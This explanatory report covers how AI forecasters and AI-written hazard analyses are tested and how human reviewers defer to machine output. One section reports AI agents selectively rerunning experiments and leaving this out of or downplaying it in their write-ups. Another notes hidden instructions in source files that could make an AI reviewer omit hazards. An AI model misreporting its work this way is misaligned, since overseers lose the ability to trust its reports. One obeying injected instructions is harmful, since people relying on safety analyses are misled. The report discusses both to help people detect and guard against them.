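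The difference probably comes from how the two sources counted hospitals that had checked only some of their models. The federal figure of 80% for accuracy combines the 63% of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models with the 17% that had evaluated some or a few. For bias, the split is 44% and 29%. The *Health Affairs* figures almost exactly match the "all or most" groups.

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The share that had evaluated at least one of their models for accuracy barely changed, from 80% to 82%. This last measure is less useful because it includes hospitals that test, for example, their scheduling model but not their sepsis model.

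These figures may still be too optimistic. Only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and they reported on themselves. "Evaluated for accuracy" could mean anything from a long silent trial to a quick look at some recent cases. In 15% of hospitals, the person answering, usually the chief information officer, did not know whether anyone had checked the models' accuracy.

Hospitals with less money and expertise were less likely to evaluate their models, and they often buy models built for other kinds of patients. They can compare a model's predictions with their own patients' outcomes without seeing its code, but a small hospital may have too few patients for a reliable check. Epic recommends tuning its new sepsis model on at least 35,000 visits. At the visit rates of Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals, one hospital would need almost three years to collect that many.

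## How can language-model forecasts and AI-written risk analyses be tested?

A hospital learns within days whether a sepsis model was right about a patient. But a language model will give a probability for almost anything, including events that may not happen for decades, so testers must first choose which questions to ask. The quickest option is to ask about past events, because their outcomes are already known.

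### Why backtests mislead

In a backtest, a language model forecasts events that have already happened and is meant to use only information available at some earlier date. Researchers get results in hours instead of months. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can reach the model.

A model tested on past events may have learned the answers in training. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff", the date after which a model has supposedly learned nothing new, to warn users about stale answers, but some later information can still get in. A 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that there was no public record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because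 newspapers had reported in October that a visit was possible. The researchers who ran this test consider a model's release date a safer limit than its stated cutoff.

Search tools also leak information from after the chosen date. A forecasting system has to look things up, so testers restrict its searches to pages from before that date, but websites edit old pages without changing the date on them. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and allowed only pages from before October 2024, when the prize was announced. One result dated January mentioned the prize. The order of results can give hints even when the pages are correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began.

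The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a question written in 2021 was whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If it appears in a 2025 test that includes only questions with known answers, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model with this information about the test can deduce the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for reasons like this. Questions that other researchers wrote from news reports after the event can also reveal their answers, because news mostly covers things that happened. Even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of one such set of yes-or-no questions.

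This flaw could ruin a backtest on disasters. If a tester in 2026 collects settled questions of the form "Will this dam fail before 2040?", the collection will exclude dams that are still standing, because their questions are still open. Almost every answer will be yes, so a model that picks up this pattern can score well without any ability to assess dams.

A newer model may have an advantage even if no answers leak, because knowing the recent news helps it search for the right things. FutureSearch, which runs its own backtests, could not rule out that Claude Opus 5 did better partly because its training ended closer to the dates in the test.

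Paleka and colleagues have no proof that these flaws inflated any published result. But most of the leaks would raise a model's score, so a bad backtest result is more informative than a good one.

### Live tests

A live test asks about events that have not happened yet, so the AI cannot have already seen the outcomes. The best-known live test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half its questions come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, and half come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or publish forecasts of them. The main measure is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of each question.

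In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap as large as the one observed could easily arise by chance. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

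The institute acknowledges that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, and that its statistical method for comparing them with newer systems grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but an up-to-date comparison would clearly be better. The institute planned one for autumn 2026.

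The forecasting platform Metaculus already compares AI with current human forecasts. In Metaculus' *FutureEval*, developers enter bots in a tournament every four months, and hand-picked professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. If an event happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professionals. The last column of the table translates each score into the probability that the bots would have given to the true outcome if the professionals had given it 60%.

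| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent to 60% from the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer result is almost a tie, with a p-value of 0.935, but the margin of error calculated from the same figures is about six points in either direction, so the result does not prove that the teams were equally good. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

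The tie also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about the same as the top bots in 2024. An organisation that asks an ordinary chatbot for a probability can't assume the answer is as good as a professional's.

### Forecasting or copying?

For questions taken from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows forecasters the platform's own probability from ten days before the forecast is due. A system could do well on these questions by repeating other people's estimates. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the probabilities it was shown.

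*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used 423,396 forecasts to test whether anyone had improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied it, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price in tests without the correction. Those tests are a fair way to judge these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

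Dominus also compared the benchmark's own basic models with and without the market price, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. The best systems have research tools that these models lack, and would probably score much higher than 51.5 without the price. But nobody runs a betting market on whether a particular chemical plant will explode, so a safety team should look for scores that a system achieved without a price to copy.

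A published score can also change even when the forecasts stay the same. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on ForecastBench fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made their predictions two years earlier. The scale depends on the difficulty of all the questions in the pool, and the pool had become harder. A buyer whose contract required a score of at least 78 would have accepted the superforecasters in April and rejected them in August.

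### Why good scores say little about rare disasters

Tournament questions have to be settled soon, and somebody has to find them interesting. In an early version of ForecastBench, half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, according to its developers' figures, which Paleka and colleagues reproduce. Good Judgment complains that the benchmark's examples of questions about real-world events include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. A system can be excellent at answering such questions and still be bad at estimating how often a valve will stick.

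The scoring makes this worse, because mistakes about rare events barely change an average Brier score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the others scores 0.125. Another who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does somewhat better than guessing on the others scores about 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, even though a safety team would prefer the first.

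The effect is far stronger for a real hazard. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and a model estimates it at 1 in 100,000. By the formula given earlier, this hundredfold understatement worsens the expected Brier score by (0.001 − 0.00001)², or about one millionth. The superforecasters' lead over the market price on ForecastBench was 0.0173, more than 17,000 times as large. A logarithmic score, like the one Metaculus uses, penalises the mistake much more heavily, but most of the penalty comes only if the disaster happens.

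Leaderboards can also reward gambling, because many questions in one season may depend on the same event. Suppose a hundred questions depend on an election that either of two candidates is equally likely to win. A forecaster who honestly gives 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score, 1. If ten gamblers choose their candidates at random, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score and ranks first. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether AI forecasters gamble this way, but they recommend testing each system over several separate periods, which anyone choosing a system because it came first in one season should also want.

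### Checks that need no outcomes

We can detect some mistakes before the outcome is known, because the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. Suppose a language model gives a 6% chance that a dam will overflow this year and, when asked separately, a 90% chance that it won't. If these were prices in a betting market, a trader could spend 96p on two tickets, one worth £1 if the dam overflows and the other worth £1 if it doesn't, and make 4p whatever happened.

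*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which Paleka co-wrote, measures inconsistency by the profit that such a trader could guarantee. Let a be the probability stated for the event, and b the probability implied by the answer about its opposite. Here a is 6% and b is 100% − 90%, or 10%. The trader moves both prices to a single consistent probability p, where

p/(1 − p) = √[a/(1 − a) × b/(1 − b)].

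For the dam, p is 7.8%. The size of the inconsistency is

−2 ln[√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))],

which is zero when a and b are equal and is about 0.0055 for the dam.

This measure has the same weakness as the Brier score when events are rare. If two answers imply probabilities of 40% and 50%, the inconsistency is 0.010. If they imply 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the inconsistency is only 0.008, although that hundredfold difference could determine whether a plant is judged safe to run. For rare hazards, a tester should use the ratio between the two probabilities instead.

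Other checks work in the same way. The chance that a dam fails within ten years can't be lower than the chance that it fails within five, and the chance that a flood destroys it can't be higher than the chance that it fails for any reason. If a model gives a 2% chance of an extreme storm and a 10% chance that the dam would fail in one, the overall chance of failure must be at least 0.2%, so an overall estimate of 0.1% would be inconsistent. Testers can run thousands of these checks with little effort, including on the disasters that live tests leave out.

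Failing a consistency check proves that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that they are right. NASA's managers could have said that a shuttle had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being lost and a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of returning, and those numbers would have been consistent but wrong. A developer can also guarantee a pass by getting one probability from the model and subtracting it from 1 to get the other.

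### What experts find in AI-written hazard analyses

Most judgements in an AI-written risk analysis will never have an outcome to compare with, so the usual test is to ask experts. In a 2025 study, Zachary Collier, Richard Gruss and Alan Abrahams had ChatGPT do tasks such as failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each part of a product could fail and what would happen next. They then showed the results to product safety experts, and repeated the exercise with other language models. Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI* that the output was inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams still thought it could be useful for first ideas if experts then reviewed and refined them.

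*SAFARI* (2026) tests language models on hazard analysis for vehicles by having them describe a dangerous situation and then rate it. In their descriptions, models often identified the main malfunction but left out the circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a bend, a slippery road or nearby traffic. A warning that the brakes respond late is much less useful if it doesn't mention that the road is icy.

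In the second stage, models often misjudged controllability, meaning how well a driver could avoid the accident. A fixed rule converts the ratings for exposure, severity and controllability into the safety level the part must meet. Under the car industry's standard, a common situation that could kill people gets the strictest level, D, if it is difficult to control, but only B if nearly every driver could handle it. One wrong judgement can therefore lower the requirement by two levels even if everything else is right. Boeing made a similar mistake without AI when it misjudged how well pilots could avoid an accident.

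Dangers that come from a combination of small problems may be especially easy to miss. For example, a little heat, smoke and carbon monoxide together can mean a fire, even if none of the three would set off an alarm. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on 60 scenarios based on sensor readings. When a single sensor went over its limit, the models were right at least 97.5% of the time on the main question. When several sensors were raised but each stayed below its limit, the models gave no precautionary warning, and their scores on the two relevant questions ranged from 0 to 0.21 and from 0 to 0.59.

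The models in this test included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are old and weak by current standards, so the results shouldn't be applied to today's best models. The design is still worth reusing, because a model that only compares each reading with its limit will look excellent on the easy scenarios, and a company that tested only those would miss this weakness.

Omissions are the hardest errors to count because there is nothing on the page to mark as wrong. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which concerns medical devices, recommends comparing AI output with expert analyses. It warns that language models may miss rare hazards and ones that arise from interactions, and may also pad a list with duplicates and generic failures. A long list can therefore still be incomplete. Experts miss hazards too, and if an AI finds a real one that is not in their analysis,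 a simple scoring program will count it as an error, so someone has to check the extra items before dismissing them. An analysis that has been online for years is also a poor basis for comparison, because the model may have learned it in training.

Invented facts are easier to catch if every hazard, cause and precaution is linked to its evidence, as the same paper recommends, because a reviewer can then check whether the document supports the statement. But Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) points out that an AI can cite a source faithfully and still be wrong because the source is wrong. For example, later analyses that cited WASH-1400 accurately would still have repeated its overconfident error bounds.

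### Running the same analysis again

A language model can produce a different hazard list each time it runs, even with the same instructions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI hazard-analysis tool that was used to analyse itself. One hazard it listed was that it would present the result of a single run as stable, and an engineer would treat a chance finding as settled. The list is an AI's opinion of its own weaknesses, so it isn't evidence of how often they occur, but engineers can measure this one by rerunning the tool.

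Informa Connect recommends running a system repeatedly on a fixed set of cases and reporting the spread as well as the average. Its example is a system whose summaries score 0.88 on average for faithfulness to their sources, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over twenty runs and a pass mark of 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 23% of runs will fall below the pass mark, and a user who runs the system once cannot tell whether theirs did.

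Repeated runs can also give a rough idea of how many hazards are missing. Suppose one run lists 40 hazards, a second lists 36, and 30 appear on both lists. The second run found 30 of the first run's 40, or 75%. If it found the same share of all the hazards, the total is 36/0.75, or 48. The two lists contain 46 different hazards, so about two are missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

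The method assumes that the two runs are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two runs of the same model break both assumptions. The model may miss some hazards however many times it runs, so the estimate of two is closer to a minimum. If even this minimum is large, the analysis is unfinished.

### Write-ups that overstate the results

An AI that carries out its own calculations may also report them misleadingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a new way of training language models. The aim was to match the improvement from a recent human invention that neither agent had seen.

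Sol achieved 15% of that improvement after a correction for its method's slowness, and Fable's method did not improve performance, but their write-ups gave a different impression. When the agents got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from whichever happened to score well. Fable wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that scored higher. In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the results, while Sol left its reruns out. Both also made their methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate, but the researchers had to check every result themselves.

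The same behaviour would be dangerous in a risk analysis. Suppose an agent runs a simulation of a plant, and random variation gives each run a 20% chance of showing a risk below the legal limit. After ten runs, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If the agent reports only that run, every number in the report can be accurate and the conclusion still worthless. A reader can't detect this from the report alone, so somebody has to see a complete log of the runs, preferably one that the agent can't edit.

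Two agents on one task are a small sample, and inventing a training method is much more open-ended than filling in a fault tree. But newer models' work still needs checking. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

### Can a second AI be the reviewer?

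Human experts are slow and expensive, so one alternative is to have one language model check another. This works less well if the two models make the same mistakes, as the earlier arithmetic on two reviewers showed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

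The overlap was larger between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and also between more accurate models. Some of this overlap may arise even when models are independent, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Two good students working separately might both choose it. Whatever the cause, a second model used as a reviewer will approve a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake.

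Better models can still leave fewer errors in total. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, while the share of its errors that a reviewing model repeats rises from 50% to 80%. The rate of errors that get past both models falls from 10% to 4%. But the reviewing model now catches only one error in five instead of one in two, so its approval adds less to the reader's confidence.

These measurements come from exam-style questions with known answers, so they do not establish whether models also overlook the same hazards in a real safety analysis. An organisation can test this by giving the second model an analysis with known errors and counting how many it finds. Using a model from a different developer should help, though probably less than people expect.

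A second AI is likely to be more useful when its task doesn't depend on its opinion. It can rerun the code to check that it gives the same numbers, open every cited document to find the sentence that supports each claim, recalculate a fault tree, or check that units match. A reviewer that ran such checks at JPMorgan could have found the formula that divided by a sum instead of an average. People can confirm these findings quickly because the reviewer can point to the cell or the sentence. There is little published evidence on how reliably current models do these tasks in safety work, so an organisation would have to measure that itself.

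A reviewer should get the logs, code and source documents as well as the finished report. A second AI that saw only Fable's write-up would have had little reason to suspect that the reruns were fishing for good scores, but it could have found the agent's own description of the reruns in the working notes. The reviewer should also start from the original documents where possible, because a summary by the first AI will omit whatever that AI overlooked.

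Giving both models the same documents creates another shared weakness. The self-analysis in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* includes the risk that a description of the system under study contains hidden instructions, for example to leave out a hazard or rate it lower. A second AI that reads the same file may follow them too, while ordinary software that checks arithmetic or compares two lists of hazards would not.

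Informa Connect argues that an AI reviewer itself needs validation, including a comparison with expert reviews and a new check whenever its developer changes the model. Developers sometimes change models without telling anyone. If the reviewer starts approving more analyses after an update, the analyses may have improved, or the reviewer may have become more lenient. Running the new version on old analyses with known errors would help show which.

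## When do reviewers defer to a machine's output?

Organisations that act on AI-generated forecasts often rely on a person to catch errors that testing missed, and some laws require this human review. It works only if the reviewer rejects the machine's output when it is wrong. In experiments since the 1990s, people have often failed to do so.

Psychologists call the tendency to defer too readily to a machine's output automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output despite contrary information, as when a doctor treats a patient for sepsis because of a false alarm and overlooks normal test results. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer who checks every item on an AI-written list of hazards, but never asks what the list leaves out, is likely to make errors of omission. People can also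 make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's output even though it is more accurate than their own judgement.

### The flight-simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on deference to machines in 1999. As Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. They also had to press a button in response to 100 events over eight short flights. Half the students had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were.

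The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and the students followed 3.9 of them on average, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. All but one student followed at least one wrong instruction. Yet the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

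The aid still raised the students' overall score from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other twelve. If those twelve had mattered twice as much as the rest, the students would have done better without the aid. This is a concern for safety forecasts because a model is likely to fail on unusual events, which can be the most dangerous.

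In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation bias. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it. They argued that it arises mainly because people doing several things at once pay less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

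In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to use the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

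A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as completely clear.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated clear, no AI | Scans rated clear, false AI finding |
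|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the most experienced mammogram readers did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Part of that difference may come from right suggestions improving their scores, because the comparison doesn't include readings without AI. The brain-scan study does include them, but it had so few readers that its result for the most experienced group is fragile.

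The mammogram results also suggest that the reviewers may have added little accuracy, or even reduced it. On the last 40 images, the suggestions were right 70% of the time. If the rates in the table apply to those images, the least experienced radiologists were right on 62% of them and the most experienced on 71%. In that case, a hospital would have been right more often using the suggestions without review than having the least experienced radiologists review them.

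Errors of omission can be just as large. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these images less thoroughly. This suggests that many of the radiologists accepted the AI's result without properly examining the evidence.

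Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

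The doctors with faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others, a difference of 18 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If all the harm came from the three faulty recommendations, the difference on those cases was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

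Participants in experiments know that no patient will be harmed, so they may take less care than they would at work. There is less evidence from practice, and it is more mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and one in ten cases led to unnecessary drugs. They still corrected a much larger share of the errors than the radiologists did in the mammogram experiment.

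*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers checked whether doctors copied the chatbot's text. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and the researchers took this as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting its text. But the test cannot detect deference when the chatbot suggests what most doctors would have written anyway, and it does not show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

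### Harsh and lenient errors

None of these studies shows whether people defer to a machine more than they would to a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a preregistered study of 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work, a list of which of the five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved 8; in the lenient version, one was correct and it deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

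When the original mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widens this gap to 0.30 points, which is where the paper's headline figure of 22% comes from. When the original mark was too lenient, the teachers' marks were off by 1.93 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.81 if they thought it came from an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

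Seeing an existing mark influenced the teachers more than being told that an AI had given it. A teacher who left the mark of 5 unchanged would have been 3 points out. Even with the correct answers listed in front of them, the teachers removed only about half of the error when a colleague had marked too harshly, and little more than a third when a colleague had marked too leniently. An organisation that replaced its AI with a human analyst would still have most of this problem.

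Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, says that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this explanation is weak. The teachers rated the marker's competence only after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the human marker in both versions.

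In a safety review, a forecast that overstates the danger is the equivalent of a harsh mark. If the result carried over, reviewers would accept an AI's false alarms too readily but treat its false reassurance as they would a colleague's. The mammogram readers are a reason not to rely on this, because they deferred to false reassurance when they overlooked cancers that the AI had missed. False reassurance is the more dangerous error in most safety decisions.

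### Friend or enemy?

In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot missile system killed three people. Failures in the system's automatic tracking and identification contributed, as did the organisation's habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a simplified version of the identification task by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

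After five practice rounds with feedback, participants saw a partly or wholly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of rounds. If the advice was wrong as often as it was right, it contradicted their first answer in only about half the rounds. If participants changed their answer only when the advice contradicted them, they followed it in nearly half of those rounds.

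Confidence in their own ability made people less likely to change their answers after advice from the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Describing the AI as extensively tested, instead of still in training, raised the rate by less than two percentage points on average. The description had a larger effect on people who already trusted AI in general.

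Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the lowest combined score, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. They conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge corrects this. The second claim depends on relatively few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was 0.86.

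These rates do not measure automation bias directly, because changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is right. The share of changes that went from a wrong answer to a right one is more useful. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share was nearly 70% for those with the most AI background but only about half for those with the least, so following the advice helped the latter group no more often than it hurt.

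### When people reject the better forecast

Other research has found people trusting machines too little. In experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants could earn money from accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students would do. They chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the algorithm perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person. The paper found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

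Businesses may also be making this mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same group, cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer errors, though they may also have been better run in other ways.

People who trust a machine too much or too little lose some of the benefit of having two sources of judgement. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions rather than creating something, such as a text or an image.

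In these experiments, people and AI together beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is probably because people who know a task well can also tell when the AI is wrong, while weaker judges overrule it when it is right. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved so much since then that adding people probably now makes the result worse on more tasks. Forecasting hurricane tracks a few days ahead may be one of them, since the official forecasters could see DeepMind's output in 2025 and still did slightly worse than the model.

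### What makes people defer?

The experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion put people in different positions, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the algorithm's mistakes and then asked them to choose a forecaster. The radiologists, doctors and teachers judged one case at a time, and nobody told them when the advice was wrong. People may therefore defer to a machine unless they see its errors, which may turn them against it.

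Reviewers can distrust a machine in general and still follow it in a particular case. Skitka's students underestimated their aid but still obeyed its wrong instructions. The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI mark students' work, but when a mark was too harsh, they corrected less of the error if it came from AI than if it came from a colleague. An organisation therefore can't infer much about how its reviewers will behave from a survey that finds them sceptical of AI.

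Expertise in the task seems to protect people better than expertise in AI. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, and people who did well in practice rounds were less swayed by advice about aircraft. Qazi and colleagues' doctors were misled despite 20 hours of training in AI, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat. The teachers' extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' estimates overlap.

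This is discouraging for reviews of rare hazards. Radiologists become experienced by reading thousands of images and learning what many of the patients had, but no engineer has judged thousands of dams and then found out which ones failed.

Workload strongly affects how much reviewers defer. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people were very good at detecting an automated system's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but missed many more when they had other tasks at the same time. Difficulty has a similar but smaller effect. In the aircraft study, participants changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

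Checking a machine's output also takes time. In the eye-tracking study reported by AuntMinnie, radiologists spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. A hospital that buys AI to get through more images per hour may therefore leave its radiologists too little time to catch the AI's errors.

The effect of stated confidence is less certain. In the aircraft study, the description of the AI's testing made only a small difference, but one sentence about testing is a weaker signal than a long, assured report from a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that such fluent writing makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

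Whether reviewers defer to a machine depends partly on how often it is right. Staff who receive dozens of false sepsis alerts for each real case have good reason to start dismissing them, and may then dismiss the real one. If the machine is nearly always right, reviewers may stop questioning its output and accept its rare errors.

### Why are rare errors so hard to catch?

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong once in 1,000 cases. A careful reviewer, working independently, is wrong once in 20. In 100,000 cases, the reviewer will correctly disagree with the machine 95 times and wrongly disagree 4,995 times, so the reviewer is right in fewer than 2% of their disagreements. If the machine were wrong once in 10 cases, the same reviewer would be right in 68% of them.

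A reviewer who has learned that the machine is usually right will therefore start to doubt their own objections, and on average this is reasonable. Overruling the machine at every disagreement would remove 95 errors and add 4,995. But a reviewer who always defers catches no errors, which makes the review a formality. The reviewer's objections can still be useful if they lead to a closer look instead of an immediate reversal.

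Reviewers' attention also declines. A person who checks 20 outputs a day from this machine will see an error about once every 50 working days, and the checks in between will make no difference. The 1993 experiment found that after about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting failures in a machine whose reliability stayed constant than in one whose reliability varied.

People are also worse at finding things they rarely see. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one. When only one image in a hundred did, they became quicker to decide that nothing was there and missed 30%.

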